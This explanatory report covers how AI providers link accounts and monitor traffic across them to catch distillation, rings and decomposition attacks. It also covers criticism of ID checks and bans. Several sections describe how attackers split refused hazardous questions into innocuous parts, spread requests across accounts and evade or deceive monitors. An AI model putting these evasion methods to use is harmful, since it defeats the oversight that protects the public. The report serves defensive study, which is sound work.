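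| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Bits added | Ring pairs remaining | Unlinked pairs remaining | Odds of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | – | -20 | 499,500 | 500 billion | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Same network range | 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 | 250,000 | 500 million | 1 to 2,000 |
| Same prompt template | 0.6 | 0.01 | 6 | 150,000 | 5 million | 1 to 33 |
| Same payment card | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 18 | 45,000 | 5 | 9,000 to 1 |

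If two accounts share only a network range and a template, the odds are about 33 to 1 against a link, though an analyst might feel fairly sure of one. Pairs of the ring's accounts are 500 times as likely as other pairs to share a network range and 60 times as likely to share a template, but there are so many more unlinked pairs that most such matches are coincidences. A shared card adds 18 bits of evidence by itself, twice as much as the network range, and shifts the odds in favor of a link.

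If the two accounts use different cards, the evidence for common control falls by only half a bit, because most pairs inside the ring use different cards anyway. In account linking generally, a match on a rare trace can be strong evidence for common control, but a mismatch is hardly ever strong evidence against it.

The method depends on good estimates of *m* and *u*. A provider can estimate *u* for common traces by drawing random pairs of accounts and counting agreements, since nearly all random pairs are unlinked. To estimate *m*, it needs pairs it knows are linked, which come from rings it has already caught. Rings that share cards are easier to catch, so the known cases will probably make shared cards look more common among rings than they are. Fellegi and Sunter also designed their model for accidental errors in records, such as a clerk misspelling a name, but a controller who learns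 that the provider compares cards may deliberately get more of them. The provider would then have to lower its *m* for cards and would find fewer rings by comparing them, although the controller would have to pay for the new cards.

### When traces depend on one another

Adding the scores for different traces is valid only if the traces are independent among linked pairs and also among unlinked pairs. For example, two unlinked accounts that share a network range must be no more likely to share a template than any other two unlinked accounts. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives city and postcode as fields that break this rule. A postcode nearly always determines the city, so adding a score for both counts the same evidence twice.

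Account traces often depend on one another too. A university laboratory might pay for its researchers' accounts with one card. The researchers direct their own accounts, but they work on the same campus network and copy prompts from each other. Suppose that most unlinked accounts that share a card in the invented example are like this, and that they share a network range and a template as often as the ring's accounts do. Once the provider knows that two accounts share a card, a shared network range and template add no further evidence that the accounts are linked.

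The true odds are then one in a million multiplied by the card's 300,000, or roughly 3 to 1 against a link, whereas the simple sum gave 9,000 to 1 in favor. About 150,000 unlinked pairs would agree on all three traces, rather than the five the sum predicted. The ring is the same in both calculations, and the difference comes entirely from the provider's mistake about how ordinary customers cluster.

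One remedy is to group traces that tend to occur together and score each group as a unit. Fellegi and Sunter suggested treating everything in an address as one component, and a provider could do the same with traces that come from a shared workplace. It would then have to measure how often unlinked accounts agree on the whole combination. A random sample can measure this for common combinations, but no sample of practical size is large enough for a combination that should occur by chance only five times in 500 billion pairs. For combinations that rare, the provider has to rely on checking cases by hand.

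### From pairs to groups

To limit or close a ring, a provider needs to find the whole group, so it has to turn linked pairs of accounts into clusters. The simplest rule is to follow the links. If account A links to B and B to C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, names a 1997 paper by Monge and Elkan as one of the first to frame the problem this way.

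Following links from account to account makes up for much missing evidence. In the example, only 9 percent of the pairs inside the ring agree on all three traces. If those agreements fall evenly across the ring, each account links directly to about 90 others, and chains of links connect nearly all of the thousand. To hide an account, the controller would have to avoid linking it to any other account in the ring, which is much harder than avoiding links to most of them.

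But the same rule spreads mistakes. Suppose a design studio has 30 accounts and a research laboratory has 40, and both are legitimate customers. A freelancer works for both, and her account shares a card with the studio and a computer with the laboratory. One wrong link is then enough to merge the two groups into a cluster of 70 accounts, with two sets of billing details and activity on several networks, which looks more like a ring than either group did alone.

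Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, encountered this problem while matching business and other records at Walmart. They give the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". It has no address, so it matches a branch in Portland and another in Seattle equally well and joins the two. A new account with no card and one short session could join two other accounts in the same way. On a public benchmark of 5 million records, following every link reduced their F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002, because a handful of common values had chained unrelated records into enormous clusters. F1 combines the share of links that are correct with the share of true links found, and 1 is perfect.

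The proposed remedy is to check groups of records before merging them. Each record first joins only its best match. When a link connects two of the resulting groups, the system directly compares up to three representatives from each, and a single contradiction stops the merge. This kept the score on the 5-million-record benchmark at 0.667. The check helped less on a set of music records, where half of the original links were wrong. Following every link lowered the score from 0.540 to zero, and the check raised it only to 0.277.

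The method is also harder to apply to accounts than to restaurants. Pavani and colleagues rely partly on vetoes, such as a rule that two restaurants with different telephone numbers are different restaurants. A ring's controller may deliberately give every account a different number, and this rule would then prevent a provider from linking them.

The pattern of links may be a better guide. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) note that two dense groups connected by a single link are probably two separate entities. They tested eleven ways of dividing up the links, using three simulated sets of records and South African HIV laboratory records. The best methods looked for groups with many links inside and few between, and reduced errors by up to 66 percent compared with following every link. In the freelancer's case, such a method would probably have separated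 the studio from the laboratory again.

Lauren and colleagues also point out that the risk of false merges grows with the population. In the invented example, if the provider has 10 million accounts instead of 1 million and the ring stays the same size, there are 100 times as many pairs. With the same *m* and *u*, about 500 unlinked pairs agree on all three traces, and the odds in favor of a link drop from 9,000:1 to about 90:1. The largest providers therefore need stronger evidence for the same confidence.

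A stricter rule makes fewer false merges but splits more real rings. Sun and colleagues say both errors cause problems for a monitor that judges requests by group. When an attack is split between two groups, neither may look harmful enough to block, while harmless requests from unrelated customers may look dangerous if they are merged into one group.

### What two social networks found

Social networks faced this problem more than a decade before AI providers did, and two of their systems produced unusually good evidence. In 2011, fourteen employees at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, removed fake accounts by hand. They worked from users' complaints, and only about 5 percent of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), designed SybilRank to give the employees a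 better list of accounts to inspect.

SybilRank assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real users, because both sides must agree to a friendship. Staff choose some accounts they know are real, and the system gives these some initial trust. In each round, every account divides its trust evenly among its friends. After enough rounds, each account's share would depend only on how many friends it had, so SybilRank stops early, after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. By then trust has spread well among the real users, but little of it has crossed the few friendships between them and the fakes. The system then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that fakes gain nothing by befriending each other, and ranks the accounts with the lowest results as the most suspicious.

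The team ran SybilRank on Tuenti's 11 million accounts and inspected samples. Nearly all of the lowest-ranked 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50 percent and then to 10 percent, because fakes that had befriended many real people ranked higher. The team estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes this way in 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours using complaints. Its estimate of how many fakes the ranking missed is confidential. Boshmaf (2016) later reported that Íntegro, a system that also predicts which real users will befriend fakes, was up to ten times as precise at Tuenti.

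AI providers can't copy SybilRank, because their customers don't befriend each other. At Tuenti, a friendship with a real user showed that a real person had accepted the account. AI providers could draw a graph of accounts that share cards or networks, but those links wouldn't show acceptance, because an account can share an internet address with a real user without that user accepting it.

SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, is closer to what an AI provider could use. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time, and it needs no data about friendships. For each action it records the user, the time and either the internet address the action came from or its target, such as a page being promoted. Two users' actions match if they have the same address or target and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour.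 The similarity of two users is the number of their matched actions divided by all the distinct actions of both, over a period such as a week. SynchroTrap links users whose similarity exceeds a threshold and follows the links to form clusters. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so the system compares only those who share an address or a target.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns that involved more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed between 99 and 100 percent as malicious, depending on the type of activity. Facebook's existing detection methods, where it had any, had missed at least 70 percent of the accounts. The accuracy was this high partly because Facebook ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, after its staff found that almost all the users in larger clusters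 were malicious. The inspections can't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

That threshold of 200 would suit a provider looking for distillation, which can involve thousands of accounts, but it would miss four accounts that split one dangerous task. SynchroTrap also depended on ordinary people behaving irregularly, and many of an AI provider's ordinary customers are programs. Thousands of unrelated companies may run a job at midnight from servers rented from the same cloud company. Some of the Facebook attackers used IP addresses at cloud companies, which was a little unusual there but is normal among API customers. AI accounts also have no public page to promote, so the provider would need some other shared target, such as a prompt template or a particular skill that all the accounts try to draw out of the model.

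Attackers could try to escape SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time or more addresses. Cao, Yang and colleagues argue that this costs more and earns less. They also derive a limit on what an attacker can do from one address with any number of accounts, but it has little practical value. With a week divided into one-hour windows, as in their illustration, the limit allows about 10⁴⁹ active accounts per address, so any protection against a patient attacker comes from the added expense.

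### Acting on an uncertain link

Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs of records into "link", "non-link" and "possible link". People have to check the possible links by hand, and Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule keeps this group as small as the chosen error limits allow. When a provider is unsure whether accounts are linked, it can slow them down, ask their holders for identification or have staff review them, and it can save bans for the clearest cases.

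How confident a provider needs to be depends on how much a mistake would harm the customer. At odds of 1 to 33, acting makes sense only if it does more than 33 times as much good against a ring pair as it does harm against an unlinked pair. A brief delay in raising two accounts' limits might be justified at those odds, but a ban would not. At 9,000 to 1, a provider can reasonably treat the accounts as one customer if it has good reason to trust the figure.

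The most direct response to linked accounts is a shared rate limit. If 1,000 linked accounts share one account's allowance, the controller gains nothing from the other 999. This is fair if the link is right, even when the controller has done nothing else wrong, because other customers also get only one allowance. But if the accounts actually belong to 1,000 students on one campus, nearly all of them lose the service. A provider with weaker evidence could keep the accounts' existing limits and refuse to raise them.

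Asking for identity documents is more intrusive than linking accounts, but it lets people clear themselves. An honest student can show an ID, which someone controlling a ring of accounts can't easily do for each one. The provider still needs these checks, but linking lets it ask perhaps a thousand people for documents instead of a million. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. That measure applies by account type, so it also affects many customers with no suspicious links.

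Facebook's experience suggests that easy challenges aren't enough. Facebook asked suspicious users to solve a puzzle or answer a text message, but 5 to 15 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected were caught again. Either the attackers had passed the challenge, or the real owners had passed it without noticing that somebody else was still using their account.

Staff review works best for groups of accounts whose traces probably depend on one another. A person can notice that forty accounts with one card belong to a laboratory with a website and a list of members, which is information the sum of scores doesn't include. But review is slow. Tuenti's staff could review 250 to 350 complaints an hour, but they were looking at profile photos and friends. Judging whether a set of prompts serves a legitimate purpose is likely to take much longer.

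Fast detection matters more to an AI provider than it did to Facebook, because Facebook could cancel fake likes after it found them, while a provider can't take back an answer. SynchroTrap needed about 15 hours to combine a week's data, which is fast enough to interrupt a distillation campaign of several weeks but far too slow to stop a task that takes four questions. A provider that waits for certainty will act too late in some of these cases, so it may want to restrict a suspicious group of accounts temporarily while staff investigate.

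A ban needs evidence of misuse as well as evidence of a link. If one account in a cluster has been used to run extortion campaigns, the provider has to decide which of the others to close with it. An account that shares its payment card and device is a good candidate. An account linked only by a busy network address deserves a review first, however strong the links between the other accounts are.

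The provider can also use the results of milder responses to improve its estimates. If half of the accounts in a supposed ring turn out to belong to unrelated people, the provider has probably underestimated how often strangers share those traces, and it should recalculate the odds before closing the rest.

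## The case for reading activity across accounts

Linking accounts by shared traces fails when a controller gives every account its own card, internet address and device. The provider still has the prompts, if its retention terms let it keep them. Supporters of cross-account monitoring argue that prompts are harder to disguise than billing details, because the person sending them needs useful answers. Parts of the same harmful task tend to involve the same software, target or technique, whichever accounts they come from. A controller can make the prompts look less alike, but usually has to send extra requests or accept less useful answers.

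A monitor that reads activity across accounts can act without anyone knowing who controls them. If a request completes a dangerous pattern that earlier requests began, the provider can refuse it before finding out who sent the requests.

### Summaries of a million conversations

Anthropic was already searching for such patterns in 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that uses language models to summarize and group conversations in bulk. A model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Clio converts these attributes into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster based on a sample of its contents. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run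 over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In studies of how people use Claude, Clio hides individuals by discarding clusters with too few accounts or conversations and using a model to remove any cluster whose summary reveals private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum size. Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without these two protections so they can see small clusters and trace them to accounts. Only a few authorized people can access those results.

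One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it closed these because they were coordinated. Staff also used Clio to find several accounts that were reselling Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped them by meaning.

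Content alone can therefore lead investigators to a ring. It is unclear how often this happens, because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many networks Clio missed or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. Clio identified the right category for 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic conversations, but that test measured sorting by topic rather than finding rings.

Clio needs a pattern across many conversations, so it won't find a single extreme case of misuse. It also analyzes conversations after they have happened, and staff have to investigate each lead because Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio clusters. Newer provider systems, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, also analyze related interactions together, but only within one customer's traffic.

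### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Distillation is a form of model extraction, which researchers were studying before chatbots became common. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for image classifiers that examines one customer's queries at a time. It measures the distance between each new image and the most similar earlier image from that customer that the classifier put in the same class. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their images by altering earlier ones in a controlled way, which produced spikes in the curve. Once it has about 100 distances, PRADA starts testing them and raises an alarm if they depart too far from a bell curve.

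On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two of the attacks within 140 queries and raised no false alarms. An attacker with one account could hide real queries among dummy ones, but needed three to ten times as many dummy queries as real ones. An attacker with enough accounts could divide the real queries among them, and *PRADA* acknowledges that this defeats the detector.

The method also relies on attackers using artificial inputs. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to attacks that use natural images, and extraction from language models often starts from ordinary text, such as encyclopedia passages or medical questions.

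A provider can instead test its traffic as a whole, without first deciding which account is suspicious. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take a window of 1,500 queries, from any number of accounts, and compare their embeddings with those of past benign traffic. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = S(past, past) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(past, new)

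Here S is the average similarity between pairs of queries. The terms nearly cancel if the new queries resemble past queries, and the result is large if the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble past queries. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing benign batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The test flagged 0.3 percent of benign windows and every window in which attack queries made up a quarter or more. It flagged 59 percent of windows in which they made up 5 percent, or 75 of 1,500 queries. PRADA, adapted to the same task, flagged 18.9 percent of those windows and 7.3 percent of benign ones. The MMD test only identifies windows that look unusual, so staff would still have to work out which accounts were responsible.

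The low rate of false alarms is probably due partly to the test data. Liu and colleagues drew their reference traffic and benign test windows from the same collections, so ordinary users' interests could not change between the two as they do in real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on real chat messages week by week, and it raised false alarms 11.6 percent of the time instead of the intended 1 percent.

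Khilar's own monitor looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same way at the same time. Each week it summarizes every account's topics and measures how they differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then compares each pair of accounts by the cosine of the angle between their differences, which is close to 1 if both accounts have shifted toward the same topics. The accounts with the most weight in the leading eigenvector of this table of cosines, roughly those whose shifts are most alike, become the suspected group. The monitor raises an alarm if the group is more unusual than the groups it found in past weeks.

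The cosine helps when a controller mixes ordinary questions into every account's traffic. The added questions make each account's shift smaller but leave its direction much the same, and the cosine depends only on direction.

Khilar tested the monitors on 17 weeks of traffic not used to design them, adding campaigns of 50 accounts in which each account sent as many queries as a typical user. The monitors caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none. The cosine version also caught campaigns padded with ordinary questions in 50 to 96 percent of weeks.

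Khilar also trained a small model on the answers from each campaign. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42 percent as much as an easily detected one did. This directly supports the claim that disguising prompts makes the answers less useful, although the evidence comes from one small student model and 3,000 queries per campaign.

The monitor is weak when a campaign makes up a small share of accounts. The campaign's accounts were 14 to 50 percent of those in view, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 percent. Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low when the share was 2.5 percent or below. The monitor also can't tell copying from other coordinated work. When groups of benign accounts ran a standard set of math problems, as a company might when comparing models, they set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks.

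### What decomposition adds, and what one account's history reveals

A task split into a handful of questions won't noticeably change a week's traffic, so a monitor has to judge what the questions add up to. To study this, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a weak model could not answer and a strong model would not. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to make them more dangerous and more difficult, which produced about 4,800 candidates. Three filters reduced these to 50:

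| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses to answer | 1,227 |
| Two weak models usually get it wrong | 50 |

An appendix to the same paper reports 7,500 candidates over three rounds, so about 1 percent or less survived. The paper used agreement among the strong models instead of an expert's check of the answers.

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The most successful jailbreak reached 18.7 percent. In the decomposition attack, a small open model split each question into innocuous parts, put them to GPT-5 and combined the replies. GPT-5 answered about half of the parts, and the small model got 50.6 percent of the questions right.

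GPT-5 helped less than the jump from 1.3 to 50.6 percent suggests, because guessing among four options would get about 25 percent right. The small model did roughly that well by itself, so GPT-5's answers added about 25 points. Attackers with better models sometimes gained much less. The far larger open model Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent unaided and gained nothing from GPT-5. Catching decomposition therefore matters most when a provider's model is much more capable than the models anyone can download.

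Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect the attack. A classifier that was given one prompt at a time could barely distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of permitted ones, with an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Training the classifier on examples of this attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

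Their per-user monitor keeps up to 30 of an account's most suspicious prompts, rather than its latest ones, so that harmless requests don't crowd out harmful ones. A language model then reads these prompts together. This memory raised Llama-3-70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but it raised the AUC of the trained classifier, a much smaller model, only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory seems to help most when the model reading it can work out what several prompts have in common.

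But at settings that caught 90 percent of the harmful cases, only 13 to 19 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found a similar trade-off. All nine models it compared detected decomposition better when they read a whole record of activity instead of one message at a time, with AUC gains of 0.033 to 0.089. But when they read whole records, the models also flagged 82 to 99 percent of the harmless records that the benchmark had paired with harmful ones.

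### A memory organized by subject

To follow misuse from one account to another, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a later paper by an overlapping team, organize the memory by subject instead of by user. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, itself a language model, reads the request and the conversation so far and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
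2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
3. The system finds the existing cluster whose center is most similar to the new embedding. If none is similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one, and the center shifts slightly to reflect it.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score and discards exact duplicates. It accumulates suspicious material this way from every account whose requests land there.
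5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from separate sessions, a second language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and at least *k* earlier entries each exceed a minimum. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

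In the baking contest, suppose the questions about butter, egg whites and the tin score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the system reviews a cluster when the scores of four requests total at least 1.2. The question about lemon glaze scores 0.5, which brings the total to 1.3. The second model reads all four questions together, recognizes the contest cake and withholds the last answer. The controller keeps the first three answers, so it matters how early the total crosses the threshold. Four strangers baking different cakes would get the same treatment. Sun and colleagues tested this weakness by adapting the design.

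The clusters make the method fast enough for live traffic. If the system has sorted a million stored conversations into 5,000 clusters, it needs only 5,000 comparisons to assign a new request to one. Most requests then go through without review by the second model.

### Recall, false alarms and delay

Brown and colleagues had a weaker model split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and hand each to a separate, stronger agent. A standard monitor caught this simulated attack about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Attackers had already used a similar approach in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

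The team hid these attacks among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations, taken from records of coding and web-browsing agents. Both the cross-account monitor and the standard one used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the difference between them came from the memory and the review. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
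|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much benign traffic, the cross-account monitor could catch 85 percent of campaigns while disrupting fewer than half as many ordinary conversations as the standard one. It was also quicker, with a time to detection (the paper's TTD99 measure) of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. The measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them.

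For about 99 percent of requests, the delay was close to the standard monitor's. The other 1 percent took noticeably longer, mostly because they had to wait for the second model.

The cross-account monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. With 10 times as much benign traffic, it caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns while disrupting at most about 3 percent of benign conversations. With 100 times as much, it had to disrupt 4.3 percent of benign conversations to catch 85 percent of campaigns.

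More traffic can send a cluster of conversations to review even when there is no attack. Suppose a benign conversation has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious, and a cluster goes to review once it holds four suspicious-looking conversations. A cluster of unrelated benign conversations has a 1.6 percent chance of going to review if it holds 20 conversations, and a 99 percent chance if it holds 200. The provider could raise the threshold or divide the traffic into narrower clusters, but small attacks would then be more likely to escape detection.

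Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor over two months. The testers could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that superficial changes in wording could spread one attack across neighboring clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. The team changed the monitor to consult several related clusters and rank the stored evidence more carefully.

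Unexpectedly, the exercise also showed that the monitor became more likely to flag jailbreak attempts as related ones accumulated, because people kept reusing variants of the same prompt from different accounts. More text within a single conversation did not have the same lasting effect. The monitor also caught 82 percent of the sessions in which testers tried to deceive the second model with faked approvals and classifier results. According to the paper, a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

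### Fifty thousand false alarms

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Brown and colleagues' standard monitor could catch nearly every attack contained in one conversation at a false-positive rate of 5 percent per session. That rate would produce 50,000 false flags in a million benign sessions. If the traffic also included 100 harmful sessions and the monitor caught them all, only one flag in 501 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, the review would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

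The cross-account monitor reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. At its strictest reported setting, with a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent, it would refuse something in 14,700 of the million benign conversations and still miss a third of the campaigns. In the test with 100 times as much benign traffic, about one conversation in a hundred was harmful. The harmful share at a large provider is probably much smaller, so an even larger proportion of the monitor's flags would be wrong.

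Combining evidence from several sessions should greatly reduce false alarms when the sessions are unrelated. If four unrelated benign sessions each have a 5 percent chance of being flagged, all four will be flagged only about six times in a million. But false alarms often occur in groups. When Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers, it found that they wrongly flagged whole clusters of harmless conversations, including requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A cross-account monitor that relied on those scores would find many accounts making similar, apparently suspicious requests, the same pattern it uses to detect an attack. The monitor might identify the conversations as being about a game, but it would have more trouble with a class of security students working on the same exercise.

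Testing larger units of traffic produces fewer alarms. Khilar's monitor tests each group of accounts once a week, so even a false-alarm rate of 2 percent produces only about one false alarm a year per group. But like SynchroTrap, it is too slow to stop a task split into a few questions. Stopping such a task requires the provider to judge every request.

A provider can also use content to extend an investigation that began with other evidence. When Khilar gave the monitor 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it used the cosines to recover 96 to 100 percent of the whole campaign. The conditions were favorable because Khilar set the thresholds using the test data and gave the monitor the campaign's size. But the result suggests that if a shared payment card exposed 300 accounts in a ring of 1,000, their prompts could help the provider find many of the other 700. The search would begin with accounts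 already under suspicion, so far fewer of the matches would be coincidences.

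## The case against identity checks and cross-account surveillance

Most people whose accounts a provider checks, links or monitors have done nothing wrong, and critics object to burdening them. According to a case study by Persona, OpenAI once thought asking everyone for a government ID was excessive and feared that a difficult sign-up would keep people away, so it compared names with sanctions lists instead. In 2025 it began asking developers for their IDs, and complaints followed almost at once.

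### Refusals without a reason

In August 2025, Mike L, a developer who says he was in OpenAI's highest customer tier, sent his documents to Persona and was told the check had succeeded. OpenAI then denied him access to its advanced models without giving a reason or letting him try again. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* (2025), he compares this to a McDonald's cashier who asks for his driver's license, confirms that it is real and still won't sell him a Big Mac. He argues that if OpenAI refused him for a reason other than his identity, it should tell him the reason and let him correct any mistake.

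Other developers describe similar dead ends on the same forum. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, someone reports completing every step and then finding "Identity rejected" in the account settings. *Requesting Staff Assistance* is from a developer whose Taiwanese ID is in Chinese and whose OpenAI account is in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. ryanlldridge mistakenly submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card. According to a forum reply, one rejected attempt can make an organization ineligible for another.

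Small developers have the most to lose from these checks. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread from April 2025, one user bought credits for the new models, but then the verification link expired and the user could not get another. Another user, who was building a company alone, feared that OpenAI might ban the account without a reason and leave the company's customers stranded. This developer had no contact at OpenAI and no leverage, and began preparing to use other providers.

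These individual reports can't show how often OpenAI turns away legitimate customers, because people whose check went smoothly have little reason to post on a support forum. A failed check isn't always final. One user in *Organization could not be verified* says the check worked after OpenAI reset it.

OpenAI's rules support the main complaint. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Some customers may get a retry or an appeal, and OpenAI will tell them so in their notice. It does list common reasons for failure, such as a blurry document or a name that doesn't match the account. A provider has some reason to say little, because a precise explanation would also show fraudsters what to fix, but that hardly justifies locking out someone whose name is in a different script.

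### Suspensions after a Russian passport check

In October 2026, several people reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts right after they submitted Russian passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relays complaints gathered by the news site Meduza. One came from a Reddit user who claimed to be a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Claude is supported in New Zealand, and the user had paid for another month two days before the suspension. Users in Georgia and Armenia made similar complaints.

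Anthropic has not confirmed that it suspended users because of their nationality, and its published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed the check with Russian driver's licenses, which is evidence against a simple nationality rule. In Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026), the lawyer Yuri Brisov suggests that Russians are indirect victims of a wider crackdown. Claude isn't officially available in Russia, so people there often use VPNs to hide their location and pay through intermediaries, both of which can look suspicious.

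This explanation fits users inside Russia better than the subscriber in New Zealand, although Anthropic may have seen something else on that account. One user shared a message in which Anthropic purportedly cited many signs of policy violations and a review by its staff. Nobody has independently verified the message, and some caution is sensible because BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic has disowned at least one viral ban notice.

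Kommersant also quotes Roman Dushkin, a company founder, who says one of his employees lost an account and registered another. If that is common, mistaken suspensions do the most harm to customers who accept the decision and don't open another account.

### Bans, appeals and shared lists

Anthropic's published process offers more recourse than OpenAI's. Anthropic gives people several attempts at the identity check and a help form if those fail. Banned users can log in to submit an appeal, and those on individual plans can export their data without asking first.

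The results of appeals seem to vary. According to Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта*, one man who used Claude from Russia lost his account after a passport check and got it back without an explanation about three hours after appealing. Another user, apparently also in Russia, appealed without success, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*.

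Few appeals against bans succeed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, so about 4 percent of appeals succeeded. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, quotes company figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the same period, a success rate of about 3 percent. The campaign wants every appeal to get a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access.

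A low success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic's bans are accurate or that its reviews are poor. The share of bans reversed, about 0.1 percent, is even less informative because many of the banned accounts may belong to a few people who create them in bulk and never appeal, while some wrongly banned customers may give up.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. If one in 200 of those bans were wrong, 57,000 accounts would have been closed by mistake. A provider could estimate its error rate by having staff recheck a random sample of bans, much as Facebook's staff checked samples of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected.

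Some users can also challenge certain moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, first through the company's complaints process and then through an outside dispute body. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature and the Sora video generator among the services this covers. It doesn't list the API, which the developers on the forum were trying to use.

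Critics also worry that providers will share lists of banned people, so that someone banned by mistake at one company is shut out everywhere. Sanctions screening already works somewhat like this, because many companies compare their customers with the same public lists. In emails published in *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that more than 99 percent of matches with sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, and often their relatives) are false. He also wrote that the top 20 watchlist entries cause over 40 percent of false matches, and that the same people often run into trouble at every company they join.

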